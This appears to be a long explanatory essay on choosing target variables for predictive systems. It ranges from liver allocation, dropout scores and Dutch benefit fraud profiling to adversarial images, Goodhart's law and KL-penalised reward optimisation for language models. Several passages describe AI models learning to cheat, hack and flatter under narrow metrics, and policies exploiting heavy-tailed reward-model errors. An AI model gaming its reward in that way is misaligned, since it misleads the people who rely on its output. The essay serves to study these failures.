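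Whether the limit is a mistake depends on the goal. A score that mostly measures urgency is roughly right for preventing deaths on the waiting list, but badly wrong for gaining as many years of life as possible. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, the scheme's own evaluation by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, found that waiting-list deaths fell significantly in the first two years, with no loss of survival after transplants. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the new system saved lives, but suspect that it did so by assessing need better, or because livers began to move nationally instead of staying within regions. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these explanations. Later results are more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that the share of patients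 who died or became too ill for the list within a year of joining it has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent since the change, compared with 10 to 11 per cent before.

The organisations behind the joint submission wanted more weight on years of life beyond the fifth, now that more data exist. They also objected that the score ignores quality of life on the waiting list, where some patients spend years too ill to work. An official review has since recommended a score based on need that includes quality of life and makes no unadjusted use of age, along with a right of appeal, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the review's draft in September 2025. These changes would alter the purpose of the score as well as how far ahead it predicts. The transplant service's medical director, Manas (2025), reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation would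 follow.

### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, launched in 2012, predicts an outcome much closer to the goal. It estimates the probability that each pupil in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time, which is nearly what the state wants to improve. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked its predictions for about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97 per cent of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 per cent of the high-risk group.

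The system ranked pupils well, but it is unclear whether the ranking helped any of them. The system uses a fixed cut-off to turn a continuous score into risk labels, so Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below it. These pupils are almost alike, except that schools are told to give priority to those labelled high-risk, so any jump in graduation at the cut-off is probably an effect of the label. They estimated a gain of 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. A gain of 4.8 points would be substantial, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also compatible with no gain. In an earlier randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, with no effect on the other outcomes, such as suspensions.

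One possible explanation is that schools had too little guidance or money to act on the scores. Another is that risk was the wrong thing to rank by. Let Y(0) be a pupil's outcome without extra help and Y(1) the outcome with it. The system estimates something close to Y(0), but a school with limited tutoring places needs to know Y(1) − Y(0), the difference that tutoring would make. A pupil who is likely to leave school because the family needs another wage may gain nothing from tutoring, while a pupil at moderate risk may gain a lot. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe that many automated decision systems are designed to solve prediction problems. Hospitals in the health audit made a similar assumption, that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme.

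Perdomo and colleagues go further and argue that Wisconsin didn't need individual scores. The state's schools are highly segregated, and five of them produce 10 per cent of all its dropouts. Once a model includes a pupil's school and district, facts about the individual add little. So targeting by school would find pupils just as suitable for help, provided help works equally well for anyone who isn't already very likely to graduate. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would also be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

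The argument depends heavily on that proviso. A counsellor in one of the five schools must also still decide which pupils to see, and a school average doesn't help with that choice. But the individual scores were also flawed for this purpose. Among pupils whose true graduation rate was 80 per cent, White pupils had scores of about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6. A low score means high predicted risk, so a counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached the White pupils first. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

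### The case against prediction and the best defence of it

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang and colleagues argue that failures like these are typical of "predictive optimization", their term for automated decisions based on machine-learning predictions about individuals' futures. They say the same flaws recur across applications, are hard to fix with technology, and cancel out the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. They conclude that people should treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids these flaws.

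For the published version, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other sources and concluded that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms". This argument is harder to dismiss because it does not require anyone to reject the developer's aims. A critic can agree that a hospital should help its sickest patients and still show that the software doesn't find them.

In their essay on liver allocation, the same four researchers use the term "target-construct mismatch" for the gap between what a model predicts and what its users want to know. They also object that pretrial risk scores can lead to people losing their freedom for what they might do, based on predictions that the essay describes as barely more accurate than a coin flip. Choosing a better label could not answer this objection.

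The best defence of prediction is a comparison with the alternatives. A health service with one liver and many patients has to compare the patients somehow, and the UK's previous system also used a statistical formula. Narayanan and colleagues accept this, and see no obvious case against using an algorithm to allocate livers, where decisions are urgent and outcomes are easier to predict than crime.

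Human judgement may not correct a bad score. In the health audit, doctors made most of the enrolment decisions, and 19.2 per cent of the patients they enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions within the same score bands would have made it 26.9 per cent, so a better label would have raised the share of Black patients far more than the doctors' judgement did.

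The default against prediction rightly puts the burden of evidence on the developer, who chose the label and usually holds the data. Expecting that evidence to be unfavorable seems too pessimistic for health care, where researchers can compare a score with several independent measures of illness and change the label when it fails. The default is much more persuasive for pretrial detention, where the available records share the same defect and the person who bears the error may be in jail.

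### A closer measure, several measures or a simpler one

Choosing a target variable closer to the intended outcome is usually the easiest remedy. In the experiments by Obermeyer and colleagues, changing the label altered which patients the models ranked highest, even though the patients, inputs and training method stayed the same. This works only if a closer record exists, and someone who knows the field has to find it. The benefits agency could replace "overpayment recorded at the end of the check" with "overpayment still standing after any appeal", which it probably has in another database.

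A more accurate record of overpayment still does not measure hardship. To account for hardship, the agency needs several predictions and weights to combine them. Suppose file A has a predicted overpayment of €2,000 and a 60 per cent chance of a suspension, and file B has a predicted overpayment of €1,500, a predicted underpayment of €300 and a 10 per cent chance of a suspension. If a suspension does €500 of harm, A is worth €2,000 − €300 = €1,700 and B is worth €1,500 + €300 − €50 = €1,750, so B comes first. If the managers put the harm at €100, A is worth €1,940 and B €1,790, so A comes first. The weights are a policy decision, and the agency should publish them as one. The joint submission on livers criticises the benefit score because the weight of each variable is unclear to patients.

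A combined measure can also depend almost entirely on one of its parts. The liver score combines survival on the waiting list with survival after a transplant, but survival after a transplant hardly varies between patients, so survival on the list accounts for nearly all the difference in scores. Before adopting an index, the agency should check how much each part varies across real files and how often removing it would change the top 100.

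The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game. He is writing about training AI models, and argues that laboratories produce cheating and flattery by relentlessly optimising imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement and task completion. He also wants models confined to clearly defined domains. Applying his advice to scores that rank people is a natural extension. For example, a pupil can do little to change a district's graduation rate, and parents can understand it without a statistician.

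But simple measures that resist gaming can still be wrong. Medical cost is a single figure already in the insurer's files, and it measured Black patients' needs inaccurately even though no one manipulated it. Simplicity helps most when the people affected have a reason to manipulate the score or need to challenge it. When the record misses part of the goal, as with hardship at the agency, several measures will usually work better than one, even if they are less clear.

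### Questions to ask of a candidate target variable

Before training a model, the agency should ask whose actions produce the record. Officers record overpayments, police make arrests, and patients and doctors generate medical costs. The agency can then imagine these people behaving differently while the underlying facts stay the same. If officers spent twice as long on traders' files, recorded overpayment among traders would rise even if no trader's real overpayment had changed. The larger that effect, the more the model's predictions will reflect officers' behavior rather than claimants' real overpayments.

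The agency should also ask whose outcomes are missing from its data, because it has labels only for the files that officers chose to check. If they rarely checked pensioners, the data contain few overpayments to pensioners, and the model may treat unchecked files as free of errors. Similarly, a defendant in jail has little chance of being rearrested, and a patient who never sees a doctor generates no costs or diagnoses. The agency can fill part of the gap by using 10 of its 100 checks on files drawn at random, though it will miss some overpayments that it would otherwise have recovered.

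Tracking each case for longer captures more of the outcome but makes the data older. Wisconsin has to wait for pupils to reach graduation age, so its model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on data from pupils who were in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. A model that predicts ten-year survival after a liver transplant would need data from patients who had the operation at least ten years ago, with the medicine of that time. The agency's choice is easier. If most appeals finish within a year, it can wait for them and accept a model that lags a year behind changes in the benefit rules.

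## Drawing class boundaries that depend on human judgement

Suppose the benefits agency wants its officers to record the cause of each overpayment as well as its size. The officer labels each case as fraud or an honest mistake, because claimants who committed fraud pay a fine and the others only return the money. The agency then trains a model to predict this label. Two files can show the same undeclared €1,200 for the same kind of household and still belong in different classes, because one claimant hid the earnings and the other misread the form.

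The line between fraud and honest mistake is a human-specific class boundary, meaning it depends on human needs, norms or judgement. The boundary the model learns is a proxy for the one people intend. It may match the officers' decisions on thousands of labelled files but diverge from the intended boundary on a file unlike any the officers have seen.

### What the data leave open

Some classes follow regularities that software can find without help. An algorithm that grouped animals by their measurements would probably put most birds together, because feathers, wings and beaks tend to occur together. Cyanide, snake venom and hemlock, however, have little in common as substances. They are classed together as poisons because of what they do to human bodies, and a chemist who knew nothing about bodies could not find the boundary by studying the molecules. The boundary also depends on the dose,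 since enough water will kill a person.

In the essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls a class an "unnatural category" if its boundary depends sensitively on people's values. Experiments can't settle a question about what people value, although they can settle most questions about poison, because toxicologists can observe which doses kill. Yudkowsky imagines training a system on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. The system could not learn from them whether switching off life support is murder. Nobody in ancient Greece breathed with the help of a machine after losing most of their brain, so the considerations that matter in such a case had no influence on the labels.

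The agency's boundary depends partly on facts and partly on norms. The file usually doesn't show whether a claimant knew the reporting rule, but an officer may find out by asking. More data about claimants cannot settle how careless a claimant can be before carelessness counts as fraud, because that is a question of norms.

### Hibbard's smile detector

*Magical Categories* grew out of a dispute about a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions more accurately than any person and would not be fooled by something so obvious.

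Yudkowsky thinks this reply assumes that the right classification is in the data. Suppose the training set contains some smiles, frowns and cats, a boat and a car. A rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits this set perfectly, and so does a rule that excludes them. People prefer one rule because they know what they want the machine to do.

Labels on some benefits files don't determine how to classify the rest. A file with 20 yes-or-no fields has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers. A rule must classify each combination as fraud or mistake, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. If officers label 10,000 different combinations, 2^1,038,576 rules still agree with every label. The learning algorithm chooses among them by its inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others.

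The count alone is a weak argument, because it applies equally to birds, which software classifies well. Most of the surviving rules are arbitrary patchworks that no sensible algorithm would choose. The argument about ancient Greece is better because it gives a reason why human-specific boundaries in particular should be hard to learn. When a new kind of case arises, people may decide it on grounds that never came up before, and then even an algorithm with a sensible bias has nothing to generalise from.

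Yudkowsky adds that Hibbard's plan would fail even with a perfect smile detector, because a powerful machine could force people's faces into permanent smiles. Smiles are a badly chosen target variable, like medical cost in place of health, and no improvement to the class boundary would fix that.

### Learning a boundary and optimising against it

The essay turned out to be too pessimistic about learning. It mocks the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves, yet in 2017 AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess with a neural network trained on games against itself. AlphaZero is only a partial counterexample, because it also searched ahead through possible moves. It also never ran short of correct labels, since the rules of chess determine who has won every new game. Fraud detection has no equivalent rules for labelling new cases.

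Human faces are a better test, because nobody can write down exactly what makes a face look right. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, responds to the worry that a machine would learn human values with one vital component missing. She points out that software which generates faces almost never leaves out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might do that, and a person listing human values from memory might similarly miss one, but systems that learn from many examples make different and usually smaller errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on machine learning, adds that language models put English adjectives in the usual order, although no programmer told them the rule.

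Face generators are good evidence that networks can learn complicated human concepts. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when a system searches for the cases that score highest, because they produce typical faces, and a learned boundary is most reliable for typical cases. A system that ranks cases picks out the extremes, where the boundary is less reliable.

Suppose the agency's model classifies 99.9 per cent of its 10,000 files correctly but gives the other ten, all honest mistakes, very high fraud scores. If officers checked 100 files at random, they would find an average of one of the ten in every ten rounds of checks. If they check the 100 files with the highest scores, they find all ten, and a tenth of their checks fall on people whom the model has misclassified. The harm is limited to ten files because the agency can only choose among files that exist. This limit doesn't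 apply to software that can generate new cases, or to people who rewrite their own files to get a favourable decision.

A classifier can do very well in ordinary tests even when its boundary is inaccurate. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. A person might have noticed the two radii after a few examples. The network trained on a million points and then made no errors in 10 million test samples. Yet its boundary, an ellipsoid that should have run between the spheres, was wrong along most of its axes and cut inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. Misclassified points therefore existed on both spheres, but random sampling had never hit one.

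A classifier's accuracy on fresh ordinary cases shows whether it has learned the boundary in the region where most cases lie. To find out whether the boundary also holds under optimisation, someone has to search for cases that the classifier misclassifies.

### Images altered to fool a network

Researchers have searched hardest for such cases in image recognition. An adversarial image is one altered or constructed so that a network misclassifies it. During training, an algorithm calculates how to change the network's parameters to reduce its errors, and an attacker can use almost the same calculation to find changes to the pixels that increase them. A change too small for most people to notice may be enough to make the network classify a panda as a gibbon.

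If people were immune to these changes, that would suggest their boundaries lie somewhere quite different from the network's. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people. They added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blurring of the human eye, then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. Participants saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, then had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of alterations upside down before adding it to the picture. The inverted pattern barely affected the networks.

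People made more mistakes with the real alterations than with the inverted ones, though in the cat and dog sessions only 22 of 35 people did worse. In another condition, neither of the available answers was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog", for example, and they chose the class that the alteration favoured more often than chance. Blurring or damage to the picture could not easily explain this. With unlimited time, however, people generally still saw the original object.

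Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could predict a network's mistakes in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people, using images that others had designed purely to fool machines. In one experiment, participants saw abstract patterns that a network had classified as familiar objects, and chose between the network's label and a random alternative. They picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. When the alternative was the network's own second choice, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob it had labelled "bagel", 91 per cent of participants still picked the network's first choice more often than chance.

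*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much this agreement means. Its experiments suggest that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance. Zhou and Firestone themselves point out that people distinguish what something looks like from what it is, as when a cloud looks like a dog, while a network has to pick a label either way. Their participants could often tell which label a pattern resembled, which is useful for reviewing a machine's errors but doesn't show that people and machines draw the same boundary.

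The small effects that remain seem to be real. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller alterations. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, each altered towards a different class, and chose the version that looked more like a given class. For example, they might choose which of two versions of an omelette looked more like a cat. When no pixel had changed by more than 2 brightness levels out of 256, people chose in the direction of the alteration 52 per cent of the time. A network that the researchers had not used to design the alterations did so 85.3 per cent of the time. People and networks evidently share some sensitivity to these alterations, but people's is much weaker.

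### Classifiers trained to resist attack

Developers can include attacks in the training. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters θ to make the average error L(θ, x, y) small over images x with labels y. In adversarial training, it minimises the average of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all alterations δ of size at most ε.

For each training image, the algorithm searches for the alteration smaller than ε that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered image. The label y stays the same, so the method assumes that no such alteration would change the label a person would give.

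This training can produce strikingly human results. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Guy Gaziv and colleagues attacked networks trained this way. The successful attacks also changed what people saw in the pictures, though random alterations of the same size did not. The attacks were small, changing each picture by at most 30 on the researchers' measure of distance, while two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. According to the essay, this is a clue that better training may eventually bring the networks' class boundaries into line with human ones.

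Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give the most direct evidence against reading too much into that clue. They paired up four of the best image classifiers trained to resist attack and assigned each classifier in a pair a different class, such as lion for one and garbage truck for the other. A search algorithm then adjusted the input of an image generator until each classifier was confident that the image belonged to its assigned class. The search produced 1,008 images. Sixty people took part, and ten judged each image by choosing between the two classes.

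| Prediction of a participant's choice | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on images built to divide them from another classifier | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four, on images built to divide the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other attack-resistant classifiers, on all images | 60.7–73.2% |
| Another participant, on all images | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other participants, on the images in the first row | 85.0–86.8% |

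The four figures in the first row must average about 50 per cent, however human-like the classifiers are as a group, because the two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers and a person's choice agrees with exactly one of them. The finding is that no classifier scored well above the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose judgements followed one classifier's predictions, and that classifier matched the simulated judgements about 86 to 88 per cent of the time. With real people, the classifiers stayed near 50 per cent even on images that all ten people put in the same class.

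The 17 other classifiers are better evidence of a general gap between classifiers and people, because the researchers did not use them to make the images and their scores were not mathematically limited. On average, they agreed with a participant 67.3 per cent of the time, 14 percentage points less than another participant did. Neither larger classifiers nor those more resistant to standard attacks agreed with people more often. All of them are specialised image classifiers, so the result may not apply to the much larger general-purpose models of 2026.

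These experiments bear on a 2018 disagreement quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Yudkowsky expected networks to keep "weird squiggles" in their boundaries that a powerful search could find, while the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought adversarial training would probably remove them, given a large enough network and enough data. His prediction was about small alterations to natural images, and the images that Reznik and colleagues made lie well outside that range. Even if he is right about every small alteration, a classifier's boundaries could still be in places that people would reject, which is just as serious a failure for anyone who optimises against the classifier.

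### Treating labels as evidence of the intended class

One proposal is for the software to treat labelled examples as evidence about which class people had in mind, rather than as the definition of that class. The software would also take into account how people chose the examples.

In one example, engineers looked for the images that most strongly triggered a dumbbell classifier and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Nearly all the training photographs had presumably shown someone lifting the weight, so the arm predicted the label as well as the metal did. Under the proposal, the software would detect that two features occur together in its examples, a flexed arm and metal with knobs on the ends, and keep them as separate subcategories. A picture of an arm alone would strongly match one subcategory and not the other. The software could then report that the picture is unusual and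 ask which feature people care about.

The agency could use the same idea. Suppose that every claimant whom officers labelled a fraudster had hidden more than €1,000 and ignored a written warning, while nobody in the other class had done either. One rule defines fraud by the amount and another by the warning, and both fit every label. A new file shows €3,000 of undeclared earnings and no warning. A model trained in the ordinary way would score this file without revealing that the labels did not settle the case. Software that kept both rules would detect the disagreement and send the file to an officer. The officer's answer would be more informative than another label on a typical file, because it would eliminate one of the rules.

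The method requires several things that many agencies lack:

- The software must divide the examples into features that people would recognise. It could just as well split the dumbbell photographs into "knobs" and "hand around a metal handle", and then its question would be useless.
- It needs a way to answer "don't know", and somebody with the time and authority to decide those cases. If the agency's two rules disagreed on 2,000 of its 10,000 files, 100 checks would not go far.
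- It needs information about which differences people consider irrelevant. Software may detect a strange fine pattern across a picture of a panda, but the pixels alone can't establish that people don't mean "gibbon" by it.

The proposal also fails without warning when every candidate rule omits the important feature. If the officers' real reason was that the claimants understood the form, and no field records this, the agency's two rules may agree on a new file and both be wrong. Software that must act when nobody is available to ask needs other methods.

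### Fraud and error in Dutch childcare benefits

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority adopted a risk classification model for childcare benefits. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model built profiles of applicants who were supposedly more likely to submit inaccurate applications and potentially commit fraud. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the model used a few dozen indicators and learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. Labels like these record whether an application was wrong but not why, so no number of examples could have taught the model to tell a parent who cheated from one who misunderstood the rules.

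The Dutch tax authority's response was better suited to fraudsters. Amnesty International reports that the authority suspended the benefits of parents whom the system selected and investigated them. It also had to prove that its fraud detection was efficient by seizing enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the costs, which gave it a financial reason to treat doubtful cases as fraud. During the 2010s it wrongly demanded repayments from tens of thousands of parents, according to *Dutch government to pay million Euro fine over racist data discrimination*. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

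One of the indicators was whether an applicant had a second nationality. The Dutch data protection authority called processing this information "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper" in a report covered by NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, the authority found that the data were unnecessary for assessing applications, combating organised fraud or classifying risk. Nobody can tell from a second nationality whether a parent meant to deceive, but a model can still use it if it correlates with the recorded errors, for instance because people who grew up elsewhere find the forms harder.

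Even a model with perfect labels for fraud would have done harm if the authority suspended payments before investigating, so the labels don't explain the whole scandal. Human judgement was no safeguard either. In a separate case about a list of suspected fraudsters, an internal investigation found that tax staff had instructions to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs of fraud risk, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the data protection authority concluded in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry into the benefits scandal.

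Sometimes the boundary depends on a fact that the agency fails to check. Britain's tax authority wrongly stripped 23,000 families of child benefit because its data falsely suggested that they had emigrated. Officials had dropped a check against payroll tax records, which could have shown that a parent was still working in the country. The National Audit Office found that the authority suspended payments for more eligible claimants than necessary, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact*. The British authority could have avoided many of its errors by checking a record it already held, whereas the Dutch authority would have had to ask parents what they had understood.

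### A pedestrian outside a crossing

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her at different times as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", but never as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier movement to predict where she would go. The board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road while looking at a phone.

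The designers' classes were reasonable for ordinary traffic, where most people in the road are at crossings and most bicycles there have riders. But drivers classify what they see by the response it requires, and a human driver who saw a shape moving into the lane would brake before deciding what it was. The software needed the class to predict the path, so uncertainty about the class also made its assessment of danger uncertain.

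The benefits agency can apply this when deciding how to handle doubtful files. Asking a claimant for a document is reasonable whether the error was fraud or a mistake, but suspending the payment is reasonable only for fraud, if at all. If officers only request documents until they have heard from the claimant, someone whose mistake is wrongly classed as fraud will have to answer a letter but won't lose the money they need for rent.

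### When the annotators disagree

People may draw a boundary differently when it depends on human judgement. Suppose the agency has ten officers label each file, and all ten call file A fraud but only six call file B fraud.

The usual practice is to keep the majority label, which makes both files "fraud". This works well when the officers share a standard and differ only through tiredness or haste, since their errors tend to cancel out, but it works badly when a minority holds a different view. If three of the ten officers always regard a late report as a mistake and the other seven always regard it as fraud, every late report is labelled "fraud", and the model is trained on labels that don't show the disagreement.

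The majority label also depends on whom the agency recruits. Suppose that fraud investigators call 70 per cent of late reports fraud, and welfare advisers 20 per cent. In a pool with seven investigators for every three advisers, the average share of "fraud" labels is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 55 per cent. With the proportions reversed, it is 35 per cent, so the typical late report would change class even though no claimant had done anything differently. Likewise, Reznik and colleagues recruited participants for their image experiments who were aged 50 or under, lived in the United States and spoke English as a first language, so the "human" boundaries in their results are the boundaries of that group.

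Instead of a majority label, the agency can keep the share of officers who labelled each file as fraud, 1.0 for file A and 0.6 for file B, and train the model to predict it. It could then fine a claimant only when the predicted share is at least 0.9, and have an officer interview everyone between 0.3 and 0.9. But the officers may agree on what happened and differ over whether to call it fraud, so a share of 0.6 does not mean a 60 per cent chance of fraud. To find out why they disagree, the agency can give all ten officers the same extra evidence, such as a record of an interview with the claimant. If their answers converge, they were uncertain about the facts. If they remain split six to four, they have different standards, and further evidence about the claimant won't help.

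Disagreement also limits how accurate a model can appear. If ten officers split eight to two on every file, a model that always predicts the majority view will match a randomly chosen officer only 80 per cent of the time. Two randomly chosen officers will match each other in only (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) ÷ (10 × 9) ≈ 64 per cent of files. A vendor that promises 95 per cent agreement with individual officers could reach that figure only by testing the model on easier files, where officers agree more often.

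For a decision with legal consequences, the agency should state whose judgement counts before it collects any labels. The law may already define fraud, and tribunals may have ruled on how much carelessness it covers. If so, officers would label files by that definition, and taking the majority label would be a fair way to reduce mistakes in applying it. The predicted distribution would still be useful for finding files that need an interview. Where the law doesn't set a standard, as it may not for late reports, the managers have to choose one and publish it, so that claimants can object to the standard as well as to their own score.

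## Deciding how hard to optimise the objective

Even with a good target variable and consistent labels, the agency's scores will differ from the true value of each check. The agency must therefore decide how far to trust its ranking. It could use its 100 checks on the 100 highest scores, or spread them over the top 1,000. Developers face the same decision when they choose how long to train a model on its objective.

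### What selection does to a noisy score

The proxy for a file is M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, then an average file is worth 0, and the proxy has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.414.

The top 1 per cent of a standard normal distribution averages 2.665, so the top 1 per cent of proxy values averages 2.665 × 1.414 ≈ 3.77. G and ξ have the same distribution, so each contributes half of that average, and the selected files average 1.88 on the goal. If the agency could rank files by the goal itself, the top 1 per cent would average 2.67.

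| Files selected from 10,000 | Average proxy | Average goal | Average goal if ranked by the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 |

The selected files' proxy scores are on average twice their goal values. Under these assumptions, the average goal value still rises as selection tightens, even though the proxy predicts the goal less well within the selected group. The correlation between the two is 0.71 across all files and about 0.30 among the top 100.

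Decision analysts call this overstatement the optimizer's curse. It comes from the regressional form of Goodhart's law and occurs even if each estimate is right on average. The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average. The expected goal is the proxy multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)), where G is the goal and ξ is the error in the proxy, so it is half the proxy when the two variances are equal.

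Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but shrinking noisier scores more than others can change it. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1, a trader's file scores 4 with a discrepancy variance of 3, and an employee's file scores 3 with a discrepancy variance of 0.5. The expected goals are 4 × 1/4 = 1 for the trader and 3 × 1/1.5 = 2 for the employee, so the employee's file should come first. If a model's €2,000 predictions average €2,000 when officers check, they already include this correction for prediction error, but not for harms the model doesn't predict, such as hardship.

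### How the tail of the discrepancy changes the answer

The calculation depends heavily on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly large values become rare. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1 per cent of values above 4 standard deviations are also above 5. In a power law whose density falls as x^−3.5, 57 per cent of values above 4 are also above 5. With normal tails, a very high score therefore tends to combine a fairly high goal with fairly good luck. With a power-law discrepancy and a normal goal, it usually comes from one enormous error on an ordinary file.

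The faulty data match that merges different people's records can cause this problem on its own. Suppose it affects 20 of the 10,000 files and adds 10 units to their scores, regardless of what the files are worth. All 20 go to the top of the list. The top 1,000 files then average 1.22 on the goal and the top 100 average 1.55, but the top 20 average 0, no better than a random draw. The correlation between proxy and goal across all files falls only from 0.71 to 0.67, so a manager who validated the score by its overall correlation would have no warning of the problem.

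El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed mathematically what happens as the selected fraction shrinks towards zero, mostly assuming that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation becomes useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful.

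| Goal | Discrepancy | Average goal as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level (weak) |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average (strong) |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Rises, then falls (strong) |

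The strong form arises because less valuable files need larger discrepancies to pass the threshold. If discrepancies follow a power law with density x^−3.5, those above any large value x exceed it by x/1.5 on average. With a threshold of 10, files worth 0 need a discrepancy of at least 10 to pass, and those that pass have an average proxy score of 10 + 10/1.5 ≈ 16.7. Files worth 1 need a discrepancy of only 9, and those that pass have an average score of 10 + 9/1.5 = 16. Among the files that pass, the less valuable ones therefore tend to have higher proxy scores.

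When the discrepancy between proxy and goal has thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting at least a fraction of about √(1/ρ² − 1) of cases, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal across all cases. With a correlation of 0.9, that is roughly the top half, and with 0.99 it is the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent would need a correlation of 0.99995. At the agency's 0.71, the rule allows no selection at all, although with normal tails the same correlation supports selecting the top 0.1 per cent. The rule can also be far too strict when tails are thick. In one of their own examples, where both goal and discrepancy follow power laws, the rule would stop selection at about 1 case in 256, but the decline begins at around 1 in 4 million.

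### Penalties for drifting from a reference policy

Instead of limiting the selected fraction, a controller can penalise the system for departing from a base distribution, which is a spread of actions thought acceptable, such as the choices experienced officers would make. Developers of language models routinely do this. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it while staying close to its earlier behaviour, called the reference policy.

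The usual measure of drift from the reference policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each action the new policy takes, one divides its probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. Keeping only the top 1 per cent of a distribution makes each remaining action 100 times more likely, a drift of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Training maximises the average proxy minus β times the KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the new policy closer to the reference policy.

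*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, one that falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that under the reference policy the discrepancy exceeds x with probability 1/x², so it exceeds 1,000 once in a million actions. A new policy could make such discrepancies occur once in a hundred actions and otherwise copy the old one. That would add about 20 to the average score for a drift of only 0.08 nats. If the new policy instead produced discrepancies above a million once in 100,000 actions, it would also add about 20, with a drift of less than 0.0002 nats. With a standard normal discrepancy, the same gain would require a drift of at least 200 nats.

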